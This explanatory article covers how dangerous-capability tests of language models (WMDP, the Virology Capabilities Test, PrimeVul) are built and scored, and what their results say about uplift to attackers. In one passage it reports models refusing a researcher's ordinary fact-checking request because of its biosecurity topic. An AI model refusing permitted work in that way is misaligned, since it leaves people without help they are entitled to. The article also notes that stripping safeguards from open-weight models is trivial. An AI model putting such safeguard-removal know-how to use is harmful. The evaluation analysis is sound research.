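# How dangerous capabilities in language models are measured, and what the measurements say about attackers' gains

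## What a test of dangerous capability is meant to show

Dangerous-capability tests are meant to show whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, most often by building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI companies, universities and government institutes run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tests range from multiple-choice exams that a computer marks in minutes to trials in which volunteers work in a laboratory for weeks, some with access to a model and some without.

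Different tests can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices did far better on written biology problems with language models than with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reported no significant difference between novices with and without models in a laboratory trial, though too few people in either group finished the work to rule out a benefit. Both findings can be correct, because solving written problems and completing laboratory work are different steps in putting a model's knowledge to use.

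### Knowledge, capability and uplift

Hazardous knowledge is information that could help someone cause mass harm. Capability is broader and covers whatever a model can do with its knowledge, such as finding a fault in a plan or putting steps in a workable order. Social scientists would call a capability a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language models. Nobody can measure a construct directly, so testers infer a model's capability from its answers.

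Car repair illustrates the difference between knowledge, capability and elicitation. A model that can name every part of an engine and the symptoms of each fault has knowledge. It has a capability if it can also work from an owner's description of a rattle to the likely cause, and then set out the repair in order. Whether a tester sees that capability depends on elicitation, which is everything the tester does to make a model show what it can do, including the format and wording of the question, repeated attempts, tools such as a searchable repair manual, and further training. A model that gives a vague reply to a one-line question may find the fault at once if the tester gives it a photograph.

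The model may also refuse to help, perhaps because the request reads as though the car belongs to someone else. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have fixed the engine. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, asked AI agents to check the facts in his own review of biosecurity tests. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reports that nearly every model he tried ended up refusing because of the subject matter, and that he went back to proofreading by hand. Those models were presumably able to check a citation.

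Users can also stop a model from refusing. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, describes a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Her team found that removing the safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial". Testers who want to know what a model can do therefore often turn off its safeguards first, as Hong and colleagues did with the developers' safety filters in their trial.

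Uplift is how much a model improves what a person can do, compared with the other resources available to them. If a car owner asks a model for help with a dead engine but would have had it running by evening anyway, using an online video and a borrowed wrench, the model has provided no uplift, however sound its advice. The result depends heavily on the comparison, since almost any model would look impressive if the owner's alternative were to work with no manual and no internet.

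### From a test score to an attack

A high test score is a reason to fear attacks only if five successive claims are true, and each can be false even when the one before it is true.

1. The model picks the right answer in a test.
2. The model can produce that answer in free use, with no options to choose from.
3. A person without expertise can obtain the answer and recognise it as right.
4. That person then succeeds at the real task.
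5. An attack becomes likelier or worse.

A score on a multiple-choice exam shows little more than whether the model picked the right answers. A right answer may come from knowledge, a guess, or a cue in the wording of the options. To learn whether the model can produce an answer unaided, testers ask open questions or set practical tasks, such as writing a working program. All of this evidence concerns only the model, so it is easy to gather in bulk.

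Testing whether a novice could get the same answer out of the model requires volunteers, because a novice has to ask good questions and judge the answers. Zhang and colleagues observed that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices did not get all the useful help the models could give. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) in technical language. A beginner may not know which question to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a beginner gains. Zhang and colleagues note that it can also understate the gain, since a real user can keep asking for hours, troubleshoot, and check one model against another.

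Laboratory skill depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people usually learn by doing. Only a trial in which people do the physical work can show directly how far on-screen text makes up for a lack of it. Researchers disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying on this protection too heavily, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

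A participant's failure at the bench may also result from wrong advice the model gave earlier. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks from AI, reviewed the conversations that participants in the laboratory trial had held with their models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models frequently gave wrong advice, including on a step that participants could complete entirely at a computer. Some participants therefore never had the right answer to work from, however skilled they were with the equipment. The final count of successes and failures does not separate these cases from failures of technique. That difference matters for any forecast, because a better model would correct the bad advice but might not make participants more skilled at lab work.

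No experiment can test whether an attack becomes more likely or more severe. The evidence has to come from the history of attacks, from what governments know about people who have tried, and from expert judgement about the obstacles that stopped them. Transformer's early-2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains why this record is hard to interpret. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, so a shortage of skill cannot be the whole explanation. Most people with the skill don't want to carry out an attack. The worry is that a model might give the skill to one of the few people who do. Even then, Guerra points out in the RAND interview, getting information from a model is one small step in a long process that also includes obtaining materials, producing an agent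 and releasing it. She adds that researchers find the whole process very hard to test from end to end, so they rely on tests of parts of it.

Evidence about the later steps in the chain is scarcer and more expensive to collect, but it also carries more weight. If novices with a model completed real laboratory work several times as often as novices without one, the model's quiz score would matter little.

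The chain can be shorter in cybersecurity. Breaking into a computer doesn't require manual skill, and a model with suitable tools can write code, run it and correct its own mistakes. When the model does the work itself, a novice's ability to understand and carry out the work matters much less, and the tester can watch the model attempt the task.

### Who acts on the results

Developers use these tests to decide how to release a model. Their safety frameworks, which are published company policies, set capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice in part to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies committed to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, and 27 countries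 and the European Union announced that they intended to define such thresholds too.

A company could in principle set a threshold based on risk, meaning the likelihood of a disaster combined with its severity, which is closest to what people care about. But there is no track record for estimating the likelihood of an event that has never happened, and the estimate may be a range too wide to act on. Capability is easier to test, so it is often used as a proxy for risk. Raman and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy and recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for the uncertainty.

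OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, gives a recent example. The company judged that Astra was the first of its models to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and that it needed stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This explanation describes the model's abilities and does not estimate how many more attacks would follow. The levels can also change. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework that contains them.

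Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also test some models before release so that officials don't have to rely entirely on what developers say about their own models. The British government has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, one of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to the lab.

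Companies and governments want to know whether a model is dangerous before it goes on sale, but a laboratory trial takes months to run and more months to analyse. By then, newer models have replaced the ones in the trial. When they must decide, most of their evidence is about the model alone, and they have to guess at the remaining steps between its capabilities and actual harm.

### Construct validity and external validity

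The conclusions a score can support depend partly on its construct validity, which is how well it reflects the ability the test's designers say they are measuring. A driving test taken entirely on paper would have poor construct validity for parking. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands for it, the metric used to score the answers, and the claim researchers make from the results. A weakness in any of these undermines the claim. In a well-known mathematics benchmark, for instance, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the official one.

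Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53 percent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review covered benchmarks of every kind, so the figures apply to the field as a whole and not to weapons-related tests in particular.

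One way to check construct validity is to compare how different tests rank models. Tests of the same ability should rank them in much the same order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. One benchmark of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Low agreement between two tests of the same ability doesn't prove that either is bad, since two teams may reasonably define "reasoning" differently. Still, a high score on a test of hazardous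 biology could partly reflect a model's general skill at exams of that type.

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, models and settings. It can be weak even when a test measures what its designers intended. Hong and colleagues watched people do physical laboratory work, which is about as close to the real skill as an ethical study can get. But they supplied a fully equipped laboratory, left out the acquisition of materials, and used models from mid-2025. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Paid volunteers from around Boston may also differ from a determined attacker in patience and in how hard they push a model for help.

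### Why testers use proxies

Testers ask models about proxies, which are safer facts closely related to the hazardous ones. They avoid asking about the hazardous facts directly because a public set of questions and correct answers about weapons would help someone who wanted to build one, and because export-control law covers some of the material.

The best-known example is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It divides knowledge into three grades: ordinary textbook material, specialist knowledge close to hazardous information, and the hazardous information itself. The questions cover only the middle grade. Specialists drew up threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed, and then wrote questions on facts that are precursors, neighbours or components of the hazardous information.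 If rebuilding a car engine were the forbidden subject, a precursor question might ask how to drain the oil beforehand, a neighbouring question might ask about motorcycle engines, and a component question might ask what a gasket does. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive material.

Li and colleagues argue that when a test asks about the facts surrounding a dangerous capability instead of the dangerous facts themselves, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that lacks the surrounding facts probably lacks the dangerous ones too, but a model that has them may still be unable to combine them into a working sequence. This reasoning about low scores holds only if the tester has drawn out the model's best effort. On one task, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zeros when they tested models without human users,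 so a low score could mean that the model was either unable or unwilling to do the task.

Proxies also give the least coverage to the most dangerous areas. Li and colleagues deliberately limited what they included about releasing an agent, and a SecureBio researcher told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side, where most evaluations concentrate. A model could substantially help with the operational side without any published score showing it.

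Anyone can look up a published test question, and a developer's training data may contain it. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. Many developers keep their questions private, which avoids this problem but prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions are any good.

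## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first version had 4,157 questions. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the set.

The threat models behind the questions divide an attack into stages. Many of the cybersecurity questions cover finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, because this is often the hardest stage, and once a skilled person has packaged an exploit, people with much less skill can use it. In biology and chemistry, where reviewers worried most about publishing something harmful, two extra specialists checked every question for sensitive content.

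That check also let the team test whether the proxies work. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they tried these on two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Both models got about the same share of the withheld questions right as of the published ones. This is good evidence that the published questions track more hazardous knowledge, but with only 122 withheld questions, luck alone can move a score by about four points. The withheld questions also came from the same writing process, so any clues the writers accidentally left in the answer options would probably help a model equally on both sets.

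The tester shows the model a question with its options and records which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability. The model can't abstain, so the test scores it even on questions it would have refused to answer in conversation.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Teachers have long used a simple correction for this. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, and each question has *k* options. The expected score *p* is then

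p = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving for *s* gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 60 percent on four-option questions into (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, so the test-taker knew about 47 percent of the answers. The correction also widens the gaps between scores. Li and colleagues reported that Yi-34B scored 76.3 percent in biology and 45.8 percent in cybersecurity. The corrected scores are 68.4 and 27.7 percent, which widens the gap from about 30 points to about 41.

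The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or has no idea, which is often false. A model that can always rule out two of the four options but never decide between the other two would score 50 percent. The formula would count it as knowing a third of the answers, although it isn't sure of any.

Language models also tend to favour particular letters or positions when they are uncertain. Whether this raises or lowers a score depends on where the test's writers put the right answers. If C is correct on 35 percent of the questions, a model that always picks C will score 35 percent even if it has none of the knowledge being tested. Testers can deal with this by asking each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. A model that always picks C will then be right on one of the four attempts, while a model that can identify the right answer will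 be right on all four.

### Answering without seeing the question

Shortcuts are harder to correct for. A shortcut is a cue in the answer options that lets a model pick the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. For example, exam writers often make the correct option longer or more carefully qualified than the others because they want to be sure it is correct.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They wanted to know how much the models had failed to learn, so they looked for shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions. When they gave three models only the answer options, without the questions, all three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273. Luck explains very little of this, because three models guessing blindly and independently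 would all be right on only about one question in 64, or 20 in total.

A model with no knowledge of biology could therefore score much higher than 25 percent. If it used every shortcut, it would get 405 questions right, and guessing on the other 868 would add about 217, for a total of 622 out of 1,273, or 49 percent. The correction for guessing removes only the lucky guesses, so the model would still score 32 percent, the share of questions with shortcuts, and that score would be mistaken for knowledge of biology.

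O'Brien and colleagues worked in this range. They trained their comparison model on the unfiltered text only until it reached 50 percent on the public biology questions. A score of 50 percent could in principle come almost entirely from shortcuts and guesses. The filtered models scored lower, so at least part of the unfiltered model's score must have come from knowledge, but the original test is a poor way to measure how much.

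The team made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that all three models answered correctly blind, which leaves 868. It still contains some shortcuts, because a question stays in if only two of the models got it right. In the other version, a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and the tester compares how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. The model can no longer compare the options and choose the one that stands out. This only works for questions that make sense without the options, so it excludes those that ask which of the following statements is true. Wording can still affect the result, because a model may rate a familiar phrase as probable whether or not it answers the question.

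Dropping all 405 questions may be too strict, however, because a model that sees only the options may use real knowledge to infer the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink listed, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling, in which case it has more or less answered the question.

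BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues' software for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, separates the two cases by having models guess the question as well as the answer. Three strong models are each given only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question. Another model judges whether each guess means the same as the real question. The software reports a shortcut if at least two of the three models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. Balepur and colleagues compared candidate judge models with human reviewers on 271 test items. The best judge agreed with the humans 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a rule of never reporting a shortcut.

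The method has weaknesses. The question a model names afterwards may be unrelated to how it chose the answer. A model that has memorised a published test could also reconstruct a question from its options without understanding either. WMDP was not one of the 12 benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues audited, so it's unclear how many of the 405 questions have true shortcuts. If half of them do, a model with no knowledge would score about 37 percent instead of 49, which is still well above the 25 percent that most readers would take to mean no knowledge.

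### Leaked questions

WMDP is public, so its questions and answers may be in a model's training data. If a model would otherwise get half the questions right but has memorised the answers to a tenth of them, it will score 55 percent.

BenchMarker checks for such leaks by searching the web for a question along with its correct answer, then having a model judge whether the test item itself appears in the results. A page that only contains the relevant fact doesn't count, since learning the fact is legitimate. The check found 47 percent of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, online. Across the benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues audited, models tended to score higher on leaked questions than on others. The check probably underestimates the problem, because it missed many pages that human reviewers had found with ordinary search engines, while 86 percent of the leaks it reported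 were real.

The 122 questions that Li and colleagues withheld could be used to test for memorisation more directly. A model that did much better on the published questions than on the withheld ones would probably have memorised some of the published ones. The comparison in the original study can't show this, because both models came out before the benchmark.

### What a low score shows

Guesses, shortcuts and leaks all raise scores, so they are further reasons for caution about high scores. They don't weaken Li and colleagues' claim that a low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. But other problems can lower scores.

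Some scoring errors have mundane causes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, reports one in a related set of biology tests. The instructions included an answer template with a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign. The scoring software treated their answers as missing until the company corrected for it. Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to score lower on badly written questions. When researchers try to make a test harder by having a language model write extra wrong options, some of the new options turn out to be right.

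Low scores also need careful interpretation when a developer has produced them deliberately. Unlearning is further training meant to remove selected knowledge from a finished model and keep the rest. Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test unlearning, and their method reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, not far above what guessing would give. The model's score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points. To check whether it still contained the answers, they trained a simple classifier to identify the right option from the model's internal activity, and the classifier did only slightly better than chance. Scores on the withheld questions also fell.

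These results support the claim that a low score means missing knowledge. But the method also removed much of the model's ability to answer harmless introductory questions about virology and computer security.

In cybersecurity, it is less clear what the model has lost. Unlearning experiments on WMDP use a collection of texts to represent the knowledge to be removed. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked how well these texts match the test by searching them for the longer words from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

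Even the lower figure is too high, because a text can share a word with a question without teaching the answer. Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and judged that four were coincidences, where the text used the same word for something unrelated. From this they estimate that the texts teach the answers to about 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are too few to support such a narrow range, and one-fifth of 46 percent is about 9 percent, which falls below it. The broader finding is better supported, since the search found no match for more than half of the cybersecurity questions, although it ignored short words.

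The mismatch affects what a drop in the score means. Hu and colleagues' own unlearning method targets the content of the texts, and it lowered the cybersecurity score by only three to five points. They argue that methods with much larger effects must be disrupting the model's general ability to reason about computer security. They have an interest in this argument, since it explains their own method's weak result, but it is plausible because one of the five questions they read requires working through a short program by hand, which memorising text would not teach. They still consider WMDP a useful measure of ability in the field as a whole, but they doubt that a bigger drop always means a model has forgotten more hazardous facts.

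A model can also lack hazardous knowledge but still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to train the missing biology back into their filtered models with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, and the models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards. But the filtered models could use the information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. WMDP is in effect a closed-book exam, so a low score is much better evidence of what the model has learned than of what someone could do with the model and a library.

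### What a high score shows

High scores on WMDP are now so common that the test can no longer show which of two strong models knows more. In 2024, Zephyr-7B, a small model even for its time, got about two-thirds of the biology questions right. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, cites an evaluation of 27 leading models in which several matched or exceeded experts on WMDP's biology questions.

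The same evaluation included the cloning-scenario and laboratory-protocol sections of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical skills in biology research. These tasks are closer to a scientist's daily work than recalling facts is. But LAB-Bench covers ordinary research, so a high score is at most indirect evidence that a model could help with a weapon.

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to be harder than earlier tests and closer to laboratory work. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio's 2025 paper on the results, explains that much of the skill in laboratory work is troubleshooting, which involves looking at an ambiguous result, working out what went wrong and deciding what to do next. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and poses a troubleshooting problem.

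Sixty-eight virologists, with an average of almost six years of research experience, submitted more than 500 questions for the test, drawing on their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The test focuses on methods that could be misused but leaves out material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

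SecureBio gave expert virologists sets of questions matched to their stated specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent even though, as *Reasoning4Sciences* notes, they had internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent. The first model to beat the median expert had come out more than a year earlier, in February 2024.

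Scores have risen since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent on the full test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all the experts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores of 55 to 61 percent for the latest models but doesn't specify which of the questions they answered.

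SecureBio released a revised test of 279 questions in July 2026. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that don't need an image, and the best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the same questions. The scores of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't show which is better at virology, because the two models took different tests.

### All-or-nothing scoring

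The expert score of 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test looks low mainly because of how the test is scored. Each multiple-response question lists several statements, between four and ten in the revised version, and the test-taker gets the mark only by selecting every true statement and no false ones.

Small differences in accuracy per statement produce large differences in the final score. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of getting an *n*-statement question right is *q* to the power of *n*.

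| Accuracy per statement | Questions right, five statements | Questions right, ten statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin tosses) | 3% | 0.1% |
| 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

This scoring largely solves the problem of lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on each of five statements gets about 3 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing on WMDP. The scoring also leaves less room for shortcuts, because there is no single right option to pick out. Careless wording can still reveal whether a statement is true.

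The same rule exaggerates the distance between models and experts. With five statements per question, the experts' score of 22 percent corresponds to judging about 74 percent of statements correctly, and o3's 44 percent corresponds to about 85 percent. So o3's official score was twice the virologists', but its lead was only about 11 percentage points when counted by statement. GPT-5.5's later score of 52 percent corresponds to about 88 percent of statements, so its eight-point gain over o3 on the test may reflect a gain of only about three points by statement.

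These conversions assume that mistakes are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. People tend to know some topics well and others badly, so their mistakes cluster. An expert who fully understood one question in five and guessed at random on the rest would also score about 22 percent, but would judge only 60 percent of the statements correctly. The published scores are consistent with both independent and clustered mistakes, and results for individual statements would show which is closer to the truth.

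The strict scoring rule is still defensible. One wrong step can ruin an experiment, so advice that is 85 percent correct may be useless, and a researcher may care most about how often the whole answer is right. But reporting that a model is "twice as good as a virologist" is misleading without mentioning that the ratio comes from the scoring rule.

The answer key also complicates the comparison with experts. Each answer represents the agreement of a few virologists, and SecureBio interprets the results as showing that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying what their colleagues would agree on. Models learn from the writing of a whole field, which may make them unusually good at this. Because scoring is all-or-nothing, a virologist who disagrees with the key about one statement gets no credit for the question, even if the virologist is right. SecureBio also noticed a few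 questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key. If 2 percent of the statements in a key were wrong, a test-taker who knew everything would lose almost 10 percent of the five-statement questions.

Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. SecureBio has a related test about human pathogens that experts consider especially likely to be misused, and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of its questions. Opus 4 did very well on the few it answered, but those may have been easier than the rest. Reflection AI used the same test and counted every response except the exact answer as wrong, including refusals, so a low score could result from refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

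A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is better evidence of useful laboratory knowledge than a high score on WMDP, because the virology questions come from problems that working virologists had run into and that a web search didn't solve. SecureBio says the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, since scientists use all of the methods in it every day for beneficial research. SecureBio's description of it as a test of tacit knowledge is true only in a loose sense, because experts have already put the knowledge into words as lists of true and false statements, and the test doesn't measure the skill of doing the work by hand.

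SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part whether a model that matched their performance on such questions would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But everyone it asked said they were not using language models in their work at the time.

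## Yes-or-no questions and forced answers

Some tests allow a model only two answers. A tester might show the model a statement about virology and ask whether it is true, or show it part of a computer program and ask whether the code has a security flaw. Like the four-option questions in WMDP, these require a forced answer, meaning the model must choose from a fixed set and cannot abstain.

Forced answers are easy to score, but they leave out a lot of information. Suppose a car owner asks a mechanic whether a car will pass its inspection and insists on a yes or a no. The mechanic may be sure it will pass, think it will pass only with new tyres, have no idea because he hasn't looked at it, or suspect that the car is stolen and want nothing to do with it. He would normally give a different reply in each case, but under the owner's rule he could answer "yes" in all four. A language model that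 must answer yes or no likewise can't qualify its answer, abstain or refuse.

### Reading a probability or reading a reply

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and then choosing one. Testers can read these probabilities without letting the model write anything. WMDP's standard method works this way, and Reflection AI used it to test its Beam model on the chemistry questions.

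The choice of method can determine whether a tester records a refusal. Suppose that after a sensitive multiple-choice question, a model gives a probability of 50 percent to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", 30 percent to "B", and 5 percent to each of the other three letters. A tester who compares only the four letters will record B. One who takes the most likely token overall will record a refusal. One who has the model write ten replies will probably get about five refusals.

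Comparing only the letters makes sense if the tester wants to know what the model has learned. But the model can't work through a problem before answering, so it may fail a question it could have solved in a few lines of reasoning. Reflection AI cautions that higher accuracy on this test shows that a model recovers more of the tested knowledge, not that its safeguards are stronger or weaker.

### Separating knowledge from a lean towards yes

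The percentage of correct answers on a yes-or-no test depends on how well the model can tell true statements from false ones, and also on how readily it answers yes. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, separates the two. The hit rate is the share of true statements to which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements to which it answers yes. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between them:

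d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, a rate of 84 percent becomes about 1, and rates below 50 percent become negative. If a model answers yes at the same rate to true and false statements, its d′ is zero, whatever that rate is.

A model that answers yes to 90 percent of true statements and 70 percent of false ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.76. It judges 90 percent of the true statements correctly but only 30 percent of the false ones, so its accuracy depends on how many of each the test contains.

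| Share of statements that are true | Model's score | Score for always answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 84% | 90% |

The model has the same sensitivity in every row. Answering yes every time would have beaten its score of 84 percent. The balanced test is fairer, but the lean still lowers the model's score there. With the same sensitivity and no lean, it would score about 65 percent instead of 60.

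The formula assumes that the model's evidence for true statements and for false ones follows two bell curves of equal width, which is rarely exactly right. Testers who don't want to rely on this assumption can publish the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Readers can't work out either rate from a single accuracy figure.

### Looking for flaws in software

Developers use yes-or-no tests in cybersecurity. *Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on its Gemini models, lists identifying security flaws in source code as one of the company's tests of dangerous capabilities. In the usual version of this task, the model reads a function (a self-contained block of a program) and labels it vulnerable or benign.

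PrimeVul, a public collection of such functions, has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, according to *AEGIS* (2026), so a model that always answered "benign" would be right 97 percent of the time. The collection also has a harder test of 435 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80 percent of their text. A model that judges code by its general appearance will tend to give both versions the same label.

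*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing models that write code, sorts the results for pairs of functions into four groups: both labels right, both functions called vulnerable, both called benign, and the two labels swapped. If the model from the worked example had the same hit and false-alarm rates here, and its two answers were independent, it would get 27 percent of the pairs right, call both functions vulnerable in 63 percent, call both benign in 3 percent, and swap the labels in 7 percent. The 27 percent is a poor result, because tossing a coin for each function would get 25 percent right. Subtracting the swapped pairs from the correct ones gives 20 percent, which always equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For a model that can't tell the two versions apart, this difference is zero on average, however often it answers "vulnerable".

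Early models barely passed that mark. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced PrimeVul, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the pairs and concluded that they did no better than guessing. In one set-up, the model labelled both functions correctly in 5.7 percent of pairs and both incorrectly in 2.7 percent. In nearly all the others, it gave both functions the same label. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60 percent on PrimeVul's single functions but only 51 percent on the paired version. If Google scored each function separately, 51 percent is about what random guessing would give.

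Newer models have some of this ability, but they lean heavily towards reporting a flaw. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 150 functions, about half of them vulnerable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92 percent of the flaws but also raised a false alarm on 43 percent of the benign functions. That gives a d′ of about 1.6, roughly twice the sensitivity in the worked example. This figure is probably an underestimate, because the researchers counted a hit only if the model named the exact type of flaw.

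The false alarms would matter more in ordinary software, where flaws are rare. If Sonnet 4.6 kept the same two rates on code in which 3 percent of functions were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul, only about 6 percent of the functions it flagged would have a flaw. An attacker would have to rule out the rest, or have the model do it.

Dahiya and colleagues have an interest in these results because they built a specialised model that outperformed the six. They trained it to answer "benign" when unsure, and it raised false alarms on only 9.7 percent of the benign functions. Its d′ works out at about 2.3 from their other published results, so on this test it was also better than the six at telling the two kinds of function apart. The false-alarm rate alone wouldn't show this, because a stronger tendency to answer "benign" could also lower it.

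### Which way models lean

Researchers have found models leaning towards "no" on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge and reasoning. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) described this bias on reasoning problems that the researchers had converted to yes-or-no form. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) then examined its causes.

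Song and colleagues put the same questions to four models in two forms. One form required a yes or a no. The other asked the model to choose between two full statements, for instance that a bridge opened before 1900 and that it did not. A model that doubted the claim should reject it in both forms. They measured the lean toward "no" in each form as the accuracy on questions whose answer is no, minus the accuracy on questions whose answer is yes. In an initial experiment on reasoning questions, the lean was consistently larger in the yes-or-no form. Much of it therefore seems to come from a preference for the word "no" rather than from doubt about the claim.

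The researchers had also checked what each model knew by letting it reason first and say if it didn't know. The preference for "no" was strongest on questions where the model lacked the knowledge, and on those it appeared in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

A model with large gaps in its knowledge will often answer no, which could skew a test of hazardous knowledge in either direction. The model will look well informed if most of the statements in the test are false, and more ignorant than it is if most are true.

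Giving the model relevant text reduced its preference for "no", and adding an "I don't know" option did so in most cases. Asking it to reason step by step usually made the preference stronger, which is a problem for testers, who often use step-by-step reasoning to get a model's best performance. But with the "I don't know" option available, the small model Qwen2.5-7B changed 60 percent of its correct "no" answers to "I don't know" on questions it had shown it could answer, compared with only 9 percent of its correct "yes" answers. For GPT-4o, the largest model in the study, both figures were below 10 percent.

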